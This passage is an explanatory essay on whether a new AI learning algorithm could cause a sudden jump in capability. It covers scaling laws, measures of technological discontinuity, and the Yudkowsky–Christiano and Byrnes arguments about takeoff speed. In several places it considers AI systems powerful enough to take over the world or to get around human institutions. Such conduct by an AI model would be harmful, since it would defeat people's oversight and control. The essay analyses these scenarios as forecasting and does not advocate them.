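# Could a new AI paradigm cause a sudden jump in capability?

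## What a paradigm, a scaling trend and a discontinuity are

For most of the past decade, AI capability has risen along a fairly regular trend as developers used more computing power ("compute") for training, gathered more data and improved their methods. Some researchers think a new learning algorithm could quickly lift AI far above that trend, while others expect any new algorithm to continue it.

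This disagreement is partly about algorithms and partly about what counts as ordinary progress. Depending on the definition, a tenfold gain in efficiency can equal a few months of ordinary progress or most of a decade's worth.

A paradigm is a basic way of building and training AI systems, and it determines how capability grows with compute, data and research effort. Nearly all of today's leading systems use the large language model (LLM) paradigm, in which developers train a neural network to predict text and then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks.

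### How an LLM learns, and what a scaling law is

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters; a large LLM has billions. Developers split a body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and feed it through the network, which outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. An optimiser then slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. Any ability the trained network has in grammar, geography or algebra is a by-product of learning to predict the next token.

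Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell very regularly as models, data and compute grew together. As a function of compute C, the loss L follows a power law:

L = A · C^(−a)

A is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary, and the exponent a was measured at about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute. The relation is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, and it held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. It is the central part of the scaling trend, the regular rise in capability as training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency grow.

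The line cannot stay straight forever, because no model can predict text perfectly. Later versions of the formula therefore add a floor E, so that L = E + A · C^(−a). Slopes also differ between experimental set-ups, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a theorem.

The first rule for dividing compute between model size and data was also wrong. The 2020 fits implied that most of a bigger budget should go into a bigger model, with ten times the compute buying about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter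 Gopher but four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier error to extrapolating from the early part of training runs, and gives the corrected rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for Gopher and GPT-3. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio hardly depends on the budget, because one term in the loss formula shrinks with parameters and another shrinks with data at nearly the same rate.

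### Three kinds of algorithmic change

Chinchilla had the same kind of network and training objective as its predecessors but performed better with the same compute. Researchers express such a gain as a multiplier, called the compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs g times as much compute to match the new one, switching to the new method has the same effect as multiplying the compute budget by g, and the law becomes L = A · (g·C)^(−a). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls g·C "effective compute" in a newsletter post. On the chart, the line shifts sideways and stays parallel to the old one.

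Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called this "shifting the curve" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that every leading company regularly finds efficiency multipliers of around 1.2, sometimes 2, and every once in a while 10. In his illustration, a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40 percent of important coding tasks, and a twofold multiplier cuts the cost of that model to $5 million. Companies then spend the saving on a smarter model, so capability rises faster and their budgets do not shrink.

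Some changes tilt the line as well as move it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, compares the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, with an older design called the LSTM. At an undemanding target loss the LSTM was 7.9 times less efficient, and at a harder target 29 times. In terms of the formula the exponent a has changed, and g grows with scale. (These were small experiments, far below the scale of commercial models.)

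Amodei used a separate term, "shifting the paradigm", for starting to scale a new quantity. From 2020 to 2023 companies mainly scaled pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In 2024 they began to scale reinforcement learning (RL) too. In RL a system tries things, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Companies used it to train LLMs to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and these LLMs are called reasoning models. Developers add RL as a second stage after ordinary pretraining. This stage has its own scaling curve and leaves the pretraining curve unchanged.

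Amodei stressed that everybody was still near the start of that second curve, where raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. A company that already spends hundreds of millions on pretraining can afford several more tenfold increases in quick succession, until the RL stage costs about as much as pretraining. After that, RL spending can only grow as fast as the total budget.

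A third possibility is to replace the learning algorithm itself. A system that did not learn mainly by predicting text would have no text-prediction loss to plot, so neither A nor a would carry over, and researchers could compare it with an LLM only by what each can do. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects such a replacement, writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) that paradigm shifts are about trying to do something different, "not about doing the same thing more efficiently".

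Amodei and Byrnes mean different things by a paradigm. Amodei considers reasoning models a new paradigm already. Byrnes counts them as progress within LLMs, though progress that is hard to express as efficiency, and the shift he has in mind comes after LLMs. His point about efficiency is debatable. If a small reasoning model matches a much larger plain LLM on a mathematics test, we can express the gain as a multiplier, but it is specific to that test and might be close to 1 on a test of historical dates.

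### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that has studied the history of technological progress for clues about AI, has developed the most detailed measure of a jump. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes a measure of progress substantially above the level extrapolated from its past. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress.

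AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* refines the calculation by subtracting the time that actually passed. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* classes discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large. The group excludes measures that start from zero, because if the measure is the number of units of a new product, the first unit always represents infinitely many years of progress.

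Its example from AI is chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware and publishes their ratings. The best rating had climbed in nearly a straight line, but in 2007 it jumped by slightly more than five years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. When AI Impacts returned to the case in *Historic trends in chess AI*, it dated the jump to 2008 and put it at four years' worth. Subtracting the elapsed year may explain part of the difference. The association had also introduced faster test computers at the same time as a strong new program, Rybka, so better software accounted for only part of the jump. Four years is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but the jump stood out because the rest of the chess trend is so smooth.

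The same arithmetic can measure a new AI algorithm in years of progress. Amodei guessed that progress was multiplying effective compute by about four a year, so an algorithm that multiplied it by ten would equal 1.7 years of progress. The Epoch AI post has a best guess of ten a year, which would make the algorithm equal to one year, but its 80 percent interval runs from 2 to 50, so the algorithm could equal anywhere from seven months to 3.3 years. Byrnes considers only improvements to the core learning algorithm after the transformer and estimates them at roughly 30 percent a year. At that rate, the same algorithm would equal almost nine years of progress. An algorithm would have to multiply effective compute by about a million to equal ten years at Amodei's rate.

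In an invented example, a new AI system comes out each year, and testers record the longest task it can finish, measured by how many minutes the task takes a human, and the share of short exam questions it gets right.

| Year | Longest task (minutes) | Exam questions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 4 | 70 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 |
| 5 | 64 | 90 |

On the exam questions, nothing unusual happens in year 5. On task length, if the baseline is a doubling every year, the step from 8 to 64 minutes is three years of progress in one, a discontinuity of two years. If the baseline is instead a straight line through the first four points, the average gain is 2⅓ minutes a year, so the 56 new minutes are 24 years of progress, a discontinuity of 23 years. The doubling is plainly the better baseline for these numbers, but the choice is rarely this clear with real data.

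*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives examples of both problems. The steamship *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But ship sizes had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend. The first transatlantic telegraph shows why the choice of measure matters. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took over a week to cross, but a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

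### Level jumps, slope changes and fast smooth progress

Suppose the invented series continues with tasks of 128 minutes in year 6 and 256 in year 7. This is a level jump, because the old doubling has resumed and the systems stay two years ahead of the old trend. If the series continues instead with 512 and 4,096 minutes, it is a slope change, because the rate of progress itself has changed and the lead over the old trend grows from two years to four and then six. Nobody could have told in year 5 which of the two was under way. AI Impacts therefore keeps the old trend as the baseline after a single jump and starts a new, faster one only at the third point.

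A parallel shift of a scaling law's line produces a level jump, while a steeper line produces a slope change that lasts as long as compute keeps growing. A new quantity to scale could produce a jump followed by a few years of faster progress, until spending on it catches up with the rest of the budget.

Jumps and slope changes often occur together. Grace found a relatively sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that someone should check, and her team had picked many of the trends because they looked discontinuous. Still, it is a reason not to assume that progress returns to its old rate after a jump.

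Progress can also be very fast without any jump. If the longest task runs 1, 2, 6, 24 and then 120 minutes in successive years, the yearly growth factor rises from two to three to four to five. By year 5 this series is well ahead of the one that jumped to 64, though no step was very different from the one before. AI Impacts makes the same point about a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI. Each round would be only a little faster than the last, but the result could look much like a discontinuity to people living through it.

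### Four tests for the reasoning models

The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 are the most recent candidate for a new paradigm. Four tests determine how strongly they support the idea of a sudden jump.

The first thing to measure is the size of the jump, in years of progress at the previous rate. The measure has to be one that people already tracked before 2024, or there is no trend to compare the jump with. AI Impacts drew up its ten-year threshold for trends in things like ships and bridges, many of them decades or centuries long. That threshold is a poor guide for LLMs because their record is much shorter, and a two-year jump would be worth knowing about.

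A change of slope takes longer to establish. It requires results from several models after the first, and the new slope has to last beyond the period in which companies could multiply their RL spending from almost nothing.

The breadth of the gains across tasks also matters. Amodei himself said the large gains were limited to "select, objectively measurable tasks like math, coding competitions" and to reasoning that resembles them. If other abilities stayed on trend, the reasoning models are more like the telegraph of 1858, which was a huge advance for only some messages.

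The novelty of the method limits what the other results can prove. Reasoning models are LLMs with an added stage of training, so a big, broad and lasting jump from them would show that scaling a new quantity can raise AI capability above its trend. It would be weaker evidence about what replacing the learning algorithm would do. Likewise, a small jump from reasoning models would not rule out a large one from a new learning algorithm.

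## Why some expect a much better learning algorithm to be found

The case for a large jump from a new learning algorithm rests on a claim about intelligence itself. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes writes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has discovered yet. His reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A fairly simple learning algorithm is enough for general intelligence, the ability to learn almost any intellectual task that people can do.
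2. LLMs lack this algorithm, and neither scaling nor extra training will give them an equivalent.
3. A system that ran it would be far more capable than today's systems with the same compute.

Therefore, its discovery would lift AI far above the scaling trend.

Simplicity alone would not produce a sudden jump, because a simple algorithm can perform poorly for years before people learn to use it well, which could spread the gain over a long period.

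Byrnes states the premise about LLMs as a belief and does not argue for it. His test is whether an AI system can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue without human help, as people can without help from any other species. In mid-2025 he considered AI systems nowhere near passing, and he expects that no LLM ever will. He thinks developers are using huge amounts of compute and research labour to work around a missing ingredient. He adds that he could be wrong and that we will probably find out quite soon.

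The evidence for the other premises comes mostly from biology.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, but only humans have invented farming or gone to the Moon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attributed most of the difference to better algorithms in the brain. He was mainly interested in AI systems that improve themselves, but his reading of human evolution applies to algorithms in general.

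Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, the change would probably have happened much sooner. It took about five million years, and Yudkowsky infers that most of that time went into improving how the brain works.

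Yudkowsky finds a further clue in the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation allows the brain to do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking had been of little use, brains should have shrunk after improvements like this, because a smaller brain uses less energy. They grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists see a similar effect when more efficient lamps raise total spending on light. Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the one before. He concedes that this evidence is qualitative and gives almost no idea of how much capability a given improvement adds.

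In a 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, Yudkowsky argued that AI researchers might come across a small design change that makes a system capable in many fields at once, because evolution had found at least one such change to the brain. In his account, natural selection did not add very many genes between chimpanzees and humans. The new genes spread because they helped our ancestors chip stone axes and outwit one another, but the resulting brains could also design nuclear power plants.

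Christiano had already replied to this argument in a 2018 essay on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Natural selection favoured animals that survived and reproduced, not animals that were useful for science or engineering. Usefulness was a by-product, and a by-product can change abruptly while what is being selected for changes smoothly. Engineers select AI systems for usefulness itself, so he expects usefulness to improve much more steadily.

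AI Impacts makes the same objection and adds that it is quite unclear that humans are so far ahead of earlier hominids in short-term physical and social success, which is what evolution selects for. A breeder who had selected for humanlike achievements would probably have produced humanlike but somewhat less capable animals with chimpanzee-sized brains. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* clarifies that Christiano's point does not depend on engineers being cleverer than evolution. The commenter would expect continuous progress even if engineers had no more foresight than evolution, as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

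Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that Christiano had explained why human evolution and AI development differ, but had not shown that AI progress would be smooth. He argued that humans are proof that a small design change can have enormous effects, and that this remains possible when engineers rather than evolution select the designs. He accused Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and then finding reasons to set aside the one relevant case that was not smooth. He did think the first AI with general ability could plausibly have a cruder design than the human brain, since developers want generality and will take it as early as they can get it.

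I think the main question is whether a series of designs, each somewhat more useful than the last, leads to the powerful one. If it does, engineers will follow it by selecting for usefulness, but wanting useful systems won't help them cross a gap in the series. We can't settle this by looking at human evolution, because nobody was selecting for usefulness and we don't know which intermediate designs a breeder would have found.

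People also dispute how much of the human advantage comes from the individual brain. In 2013, Yudkowsky set out the case against his own view. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and share what they know through speech and writing. If most of our success comes from our numbers and shared knowledge, the Moon landings are weak evidence of what a better brain algorithm can do alone, and the gain might be impossible to repeat. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees with a device for passing skills directly from brain to brain would still probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. He also suggests that humans may have made only a small start on sharing knowledge, since AI systems could copy complete skills from one to another.

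That last point applies less to a new algorithm than to AI in general, because LLMs already learn from a large part of what humanity has written down, and developers can already copy them. To the extent that shared knowledge explains the human jump, LLMs have had much of the benefit, and a new algorithm would have to offer something else. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also attributes the sudden human advance to "evolution-specific reasons", and so rejects it as a model for AI training.

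According to AI Impacts, the comparison with apes could be more convincing if researchers showed both that individual humans are radically better than apes on particular cognitive measures and that this advantage matters more for our success than the ability to share innovations. It would also help to know whether evolution was indirectly selecting for those cognitive abilities.

Even if individual brains account for most of humans' advantage over chimpanzees, the comparison has two limits. A chimpanzee brain is already extremely complicated, so a small step from chimpanzee to human does not show that the whole design is simple. The comparison also does not show whether LLMs are like chimpanzees, one insight short of generality, or on a different route altogether.

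Most people who have followed this debate closely have ended up uncertain. In *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, Gloor (2019) wrote that he had seen no convincing rebuttal in the 14 months since Christiano and AI Impacts published their criticisms of the fast view, and that he gave that view less weight the longer none appeared. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply but reports only a small update towards very fast takeoff. Christiano still gave fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

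### The cortex as an existence proof

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts in a random state and acquires its abilities from experience. Vision, language, movement and scientific reasoning would then all come from the same algorithm.

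Readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform can apply Byrnes's argument to the whole brain. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. Yet with this one design, unmodified, people invented science, computers and rockets, which have no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. A person can get better at operating an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without a new kind of brain or a research project. Byrnes expects the same of a future AI, with developers building one design and its copies teaching themselves industrial design or robotics.

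The size of the genome sets only a loose limit on how complex the brain's design can be. The genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so at two bits per letter it holds about 750 megabytes. Only part of this concerns the brain, but even a tenth would be a very long program. The genome holds far less information than the finished brain, which shows that most of the brain's information comes from learning, but a few insights might still not be enough to reproduce the design.

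Simplicity does not distinguish the brain from an LLM either. A bare-bones program that defines and trains an LLM is a few hundred lines long, and the complexity of the trained model comes from its data. LLMs are therefore already an example of a simple algorithm that can learn a great deal. One reason AI Impacts lists for believing in a single algorithm is that deep learning, the use of large neural networks, might already be it. In that case, the remaining work is to add hardware and make adjustments. So the argument for a jump depends heavily on the claim that LLMs lack something essential, which Byrnes does not defend.

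The brain proves that a physical system can learn to do everything humans do. It is also good evidence that there are learning algorithms we do not understand. According to Byrnes, neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what each cortical layer does. The simulations based on these theories are toy models with no practical use, whereas a correct and complete theory would yield a program that could reason and run companies.

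We can't infer from the brain how well a first artificial version of it would perform. Birds were proof that flight was possible, but the first powered aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, as Grace notes in her history of discontinuities. An imperfect copy of the brain's algorithm could be similarly limited.

There is no good reason to think that the gains would stop at human level. Yudkowsky points out that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and that we play chess with a visual system that evolved to spot tigers. He takes this, together with a large body of research on errors in human reasoning, as evidence that the brain is far from the best possible design. This supports the possibility of algorithms better than the brain's, but it does not show that researchers can find one, and so far they have not matched the brain's.

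### "One algorithm" and the historical record

In 2018 AI Impacts examined a general version of the argument under the heading "One algorithm". If a technology is simple, people may find it in very few steps, perhaps one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring a lot of progress. The page gives three reasons to think intelligence might be like this. First, intelligence evolved relatively quickly. Second, some people find it conceivable that the mental moves needed for the board game Go are nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Third, deep learning may already be the algorithm.

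AI Impacts finds the argument weak because people have invented many simple things and sudden large jumps are rare. Even if simple inventions cause more jumps than complicated ones, the chance that any one of them causes a jump should still be low. Someone could reply that intelligence is simple in a way none of those inventions was, but they would need a strong reason to believe intelligence is so unusual.

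The group would change its mind if it saw both a strong reason to think intelligence is especially simple compared with other innovations, and evidence that very simple innovations tend to cause discontinuities, which earlier searches had missed. Byrnes's argument from the cortex addresses only the first, and the second requires historical data.

AI Impacts published the fullest version of its historical study in April 2020. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to the price of books. In 20 of them at least one advance was ten or more years ahead of the previous trend. In 12, or 32 percent, at least one advance was more than a century ahead and also "robust", meaning that the researchers judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events caused these large, robust jumps, some of them in more than one trend:

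| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
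| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of crossing with a military payload | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

AI Impacts describes the 32 percent as something like an upper bound, given how it picked the trends. Many of the trends also cover centuries, and large, robust jumps occurred on average once per thousand years of a trend. At that rate, any one trend would have about a 2 percent chance of such a jump in 20 years. *a prior for technological discontinuities* uses a different method and estimates a lower share, 8 percent. It counts 12 big discontinuities among 50 technologies and assumes that a third of those discontinuities would hold up as large and robust under closer study, which leaves 4 in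 50. The post suggests that even this may be too high.

The 2020 results weaken AI Impacts' objection a little. When the group called the "one algorithm" argument weak, it had verified only around five jumps of more than ten years of progress. By 2020 it had found 15 events with robust jumps of that size and another 48 with less clear ones. Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Large, robust ones accounted for 14 percent of progress in the trends.

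AI Impacts found far fewer discontinuities in measures close to what a product is for than in features of the product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends in product features had 4.6 discontinuities each on average, and the other 22 had 0.7. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its job had only two discontinuities in total, neither equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a huge advance in energy per kilogram but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. The ability to do useful intellectual work is closer to a measure of how well a product does its job than to a feature, which is evidence against a jump, although six trends are very few to go on.

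The only AI trend in the study besides chess was image recognition, and it had no ten-year jump either. The 2012 neural network AlexNet was an important advance, but it was only a few years ahead of the trend, which was based on just two years of earlier data.

These cases don't make clear whether new insights cause more jumps than other kinds of progress. Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors both followed discoveries in basic science, while the Paris Gun and the *Great Eastern* seem to have come about because someone decided to build something extreme. Grace lists the role of insights as an open question. She estimates that the twentieth century had about 70 scientific advances as important as those behind the bomb and the superconductors, and that probably far fewer led immediately to a new capability. Nobody has systematically collected this kind of evidence, which AI Impacts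 wanted about simple innovations.

The historical base rate is a reason to doubt jumps of decades or centuries, but it is much weaker evidence against jumps of two to five years. At Amodei's rate, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would put AI about five years ahead of trend, which is too little to appear in AI Impacts' count but would still shock the AI industry.

### Why has nobody found it already?

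One objection is that companies have spent billions of dollars on AI and a much better algorithm would be worth a fortune, so if one existed, someone should have found it by now. Byrnes, who associates this objection with Christiano, concedes that history supports it, since technologies that could be extremely profitable rarely see a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier. He offers some exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

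These examples differ from AI in important ways. Nobody was spending billions on better suitcases, so the wheeled suitcase shows only that people can overlook a simple idea when few are looking. The torpedo bat is more relevant because professional baseball has plenty of money and strong competition, but moving the bat's weight improves hitting only modestly. Bitcoin created something valuable from a fairly compact idea, but no large industry had been trying to build that kind of currency, whereas a large industry has been working on AI for years.

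The chain reaction was as powerful as the argument requires, but it did not go unnoticed for decades. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission when they achieved the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. Building a weapon was also expensive. Grace puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The case shows that a new physical principle can lead to an enormous jump within a few years, but not that a large industry can miss such a principle for a long time.

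Byrnes also compares the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof would earn a million-dollar prize and lasting fame, but mathematicians have not found one. He argues that even billions of dollars might not have produced a proof, and that the difficulty does not mean the proof must be long and intricate, since many elegant proofs took a lot of work to find. This fairly answers anyone who thinks a large reward guarantees success. But we cannot yet know whether the hypothesis has a short proof, so it cannot serve as an example of a simple solution that took a long time to find.

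His example from statistics fits better. He writes that researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others provided a simple and elegant framework. This supports the claim that simple ideas can be hard to find, even for capable people who want them. But it doesn't show how much such an idea can achieve at once, because a clearer theory of causation is not a measured jump in what a technology can do.

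The easier a much better learning algorithm would be to find, the more strongly a failed search suggests that it doesn't exist. As a hypothetical example, someone might initially think there is a 50 percent chance that such an algorithm exists. If it existed and researchers had a 30 percent chance of finding it each decade, four decades without success would lower that probability to about 19 percent. If they had only a 5 percent chance each decade, it would fall to about 45 percent.

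Byrnes would not start from even odds, because the brain already shows that an algorithm for general intelligence exists. He takes the lack of success as evidence that the cortex is hard to understand. He says people have spent decades and billions of dollars on it, so neglect is a poor explanation for the failure. The same difficulty could easily last for decades more.

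## Whether the first useful version would already be powerful

Finding a much better learning algorithm would not by itself cause a sudden jump in AI capability. If the first useful version is only a little better than existing systems, companies will sell it and keep improving it, and capability will rise in steps that outsiders can observe. A jump happens only if the versions before the powerful one are so poor that hardly anyone uses them.

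### Christiano's argument and his test

Paul Christiano argued against such a gap in his 2018 essay on takeoff. He expects someone to build a very powerful AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, because a slightly worse system would already be extremely valuable. By the same reasoning, if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that would merely transform it. He also expects systems that are mediocre at improving AI to come before systems that are great at it.

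To make the disagreement testable, Christiano defined slow takeoff by the growth of world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had classified takeoffs by how long they last, calling them slow if they take decades or centuries, moderate if they take months or years, and fast if they take minutes to days. But as AI Impacts points out, people seldom specify what has to happen before a takeoff counts as having occurred.

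Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. World output doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth, while doubling in four years takes 19 percent. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than anything in mainstream views.

A calculation in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little warning the economy might give. Suppose AI can replace human labour completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the years around the first one-year doubling look like this:

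| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100 |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and a little ordinary growth in the human part would complete the doubling. This world therefore passes Christiano's test, even though AI adds only 2 percent to output in year 1 and doubles it in year 5.

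If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the economy's first one-year doubling would start when AI produced only an eighth as much as humans. AI would have added only about an eighth to the economy over the previous four years, so the world would fail the test even though AI output had grown at a steady rate. A failed test can therefore mean that progress was very fast, and it does not prove that a weaker version was missing.

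Christiano gave a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, which roughly means that this test is not met. He gave a 10 to 20 percent chance to the more extreme kind that Eliezer Yudkowsky expects.

### Nineteen insights out of twenty

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky agreed that a powerful AI would have precursors of some sort. But he argued that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the final system's ability, and that even if it did, it need not have anything like 95 percent of the effect on the world.

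One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built at the University of Chicago. An hour before it sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so, but it was producing hardly any power. A reactor's behavior depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average, and a small change in that number around 1 makes a large difference. At 0.999, a burst of fissions shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size over 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold.

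He also pointed to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Most of its components already existed, but no series of gradually stronger programs led up to it. Similarly, no one launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

The gap between ability and effect comes from institutional delays instead. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour would save little time if people can already do it in a day and regulators then take months or years. Self-driving cars would also have to wait for approval. World output could therefore stay on its usual path while AI improved a great deal, until some system was powerful enough to get around these institutions. Yudkowsky could be right about this, and Christiano's test could fail, even if AI systems themselves improved gradually.

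Christiano replied that individual projects often fail until someone adds a missing piece, but that this rarely happens to the best system in a field, because leading projects have already made the easy gains. In his view, AlphaGo was a leap because a large laboratory entered a field previously led by individual programmers, and even then the leap amounted to only a few years of progress. He expects AI companies to have invested enormous sums by the time AI becomes dangerous, which would make them much harder to overtake in this way. He also argued that if a world-ending system could come from nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come from nowhere too.

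Yudkowsky's examples mix up a finished design that is missing one part with the best design people could build without knowing about that part. Removing one part from a finished design can make it useless, as with a locomotive without its main valve. But engineers who have never heard of a part design around its absence. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines lacked James Watt's later invention, the separate condenser, and wasted most of their fuel, but they pumped water out of mines for decades. The relevant precursor is the best system people can build from the 19 insights they have, which may look quite unlike the final design. But nothing can substitute for a nuclear chain reaction, and a bomb that falls just short of one is useless.

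Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo is also consistent with a jump. A new learning algorithm might well start with a few academics or a small company. If large companies then adopted it, spending on it could rise a thousandfold within a year or two, the kind of change he thinks produced AlphaGo's lead.

### Byrnes's argument from imitation

Steven Byrnes accepts that a brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well, but he doubts the bad versions would be useful. His reason, given in *Foom & Doom 1*, is that LLMs and brains acquire their abilities in different ways.

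In his account, LLMs get almost all their power from imitating human text. Developers get impressive abilities early because people have already done the thinking and written it down. He believes imitation also limits LLMs to existing human knowledge, and that it is unclear how developers can get AI much beyond it.

People also learn from one another, but not the way LLMs learn from text. When Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she notices and asks what he means. She doesn't usually start saying the same thing in similar situations, whereas an LLM trained on Bob's words would tend to. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had grown up without a language even created their own sign language, with its own grammar. Byrnes expects that an LLM whose training data contained no grammatical language would never produce any.

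He concludes that a brain-like AI would have to start from scratch and work its way up to human understanding. He compares it to AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. He writes that it takes a lot of work to bring such a system to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to make it far stronger.

A new kind of AI will attract little money or attention while it has only the understanding of a mouse or a toddler, because LLMs will be better at almost any intellectual work that someone might pay for. To become useful, it has to use language and do valuable work that LLMs cannot. Byrnes says that every obstacle to superintelligence he can imagine would also keep a system from getting this far. A system that did get this far would therefore have overcome all of those obstacles and be nearly finished. Developers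 could then enlarge it, speed it up, make it more curious, or run many copies and merge what the copies had learned.

On this argument, LLMs make a jump more likely. Without them, a brain-like AI with the mind of a ten-year-old would be an astonishing product, and companies would spend billions improving it. Because LLMs are so capable, the same system might look like a scientific curiosity. The better LLMs become, the further a rival paradigm can develop before anyone has a commercial reason to use it.

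But a rival could succeed first where LLMs are weak. Byrnes allows that an early version might make money in robotics, but he would not count this as crossing his threshold, which requires impressive intellectual work or a widespread belief that the method leads to general AI. He compares such a version to probabilistic programming, which has some enthusiastic users and a few niche products but is ignored by most people. That seems too dismissive if the product is a robot that can learn an unfamiliar job in an afternoon. Manufacturers would want it, and their purchases would fund many further versions.

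The step about obstacles is also hard to check, because nobody knows the algorithm yet and so nobody can list what will go wrong when people try to build it. Some obstacles might prevent a system from doing a scientist's work but not from doing useful work at the level of an average adult.

### Byrnes's estimates of research, time and compute

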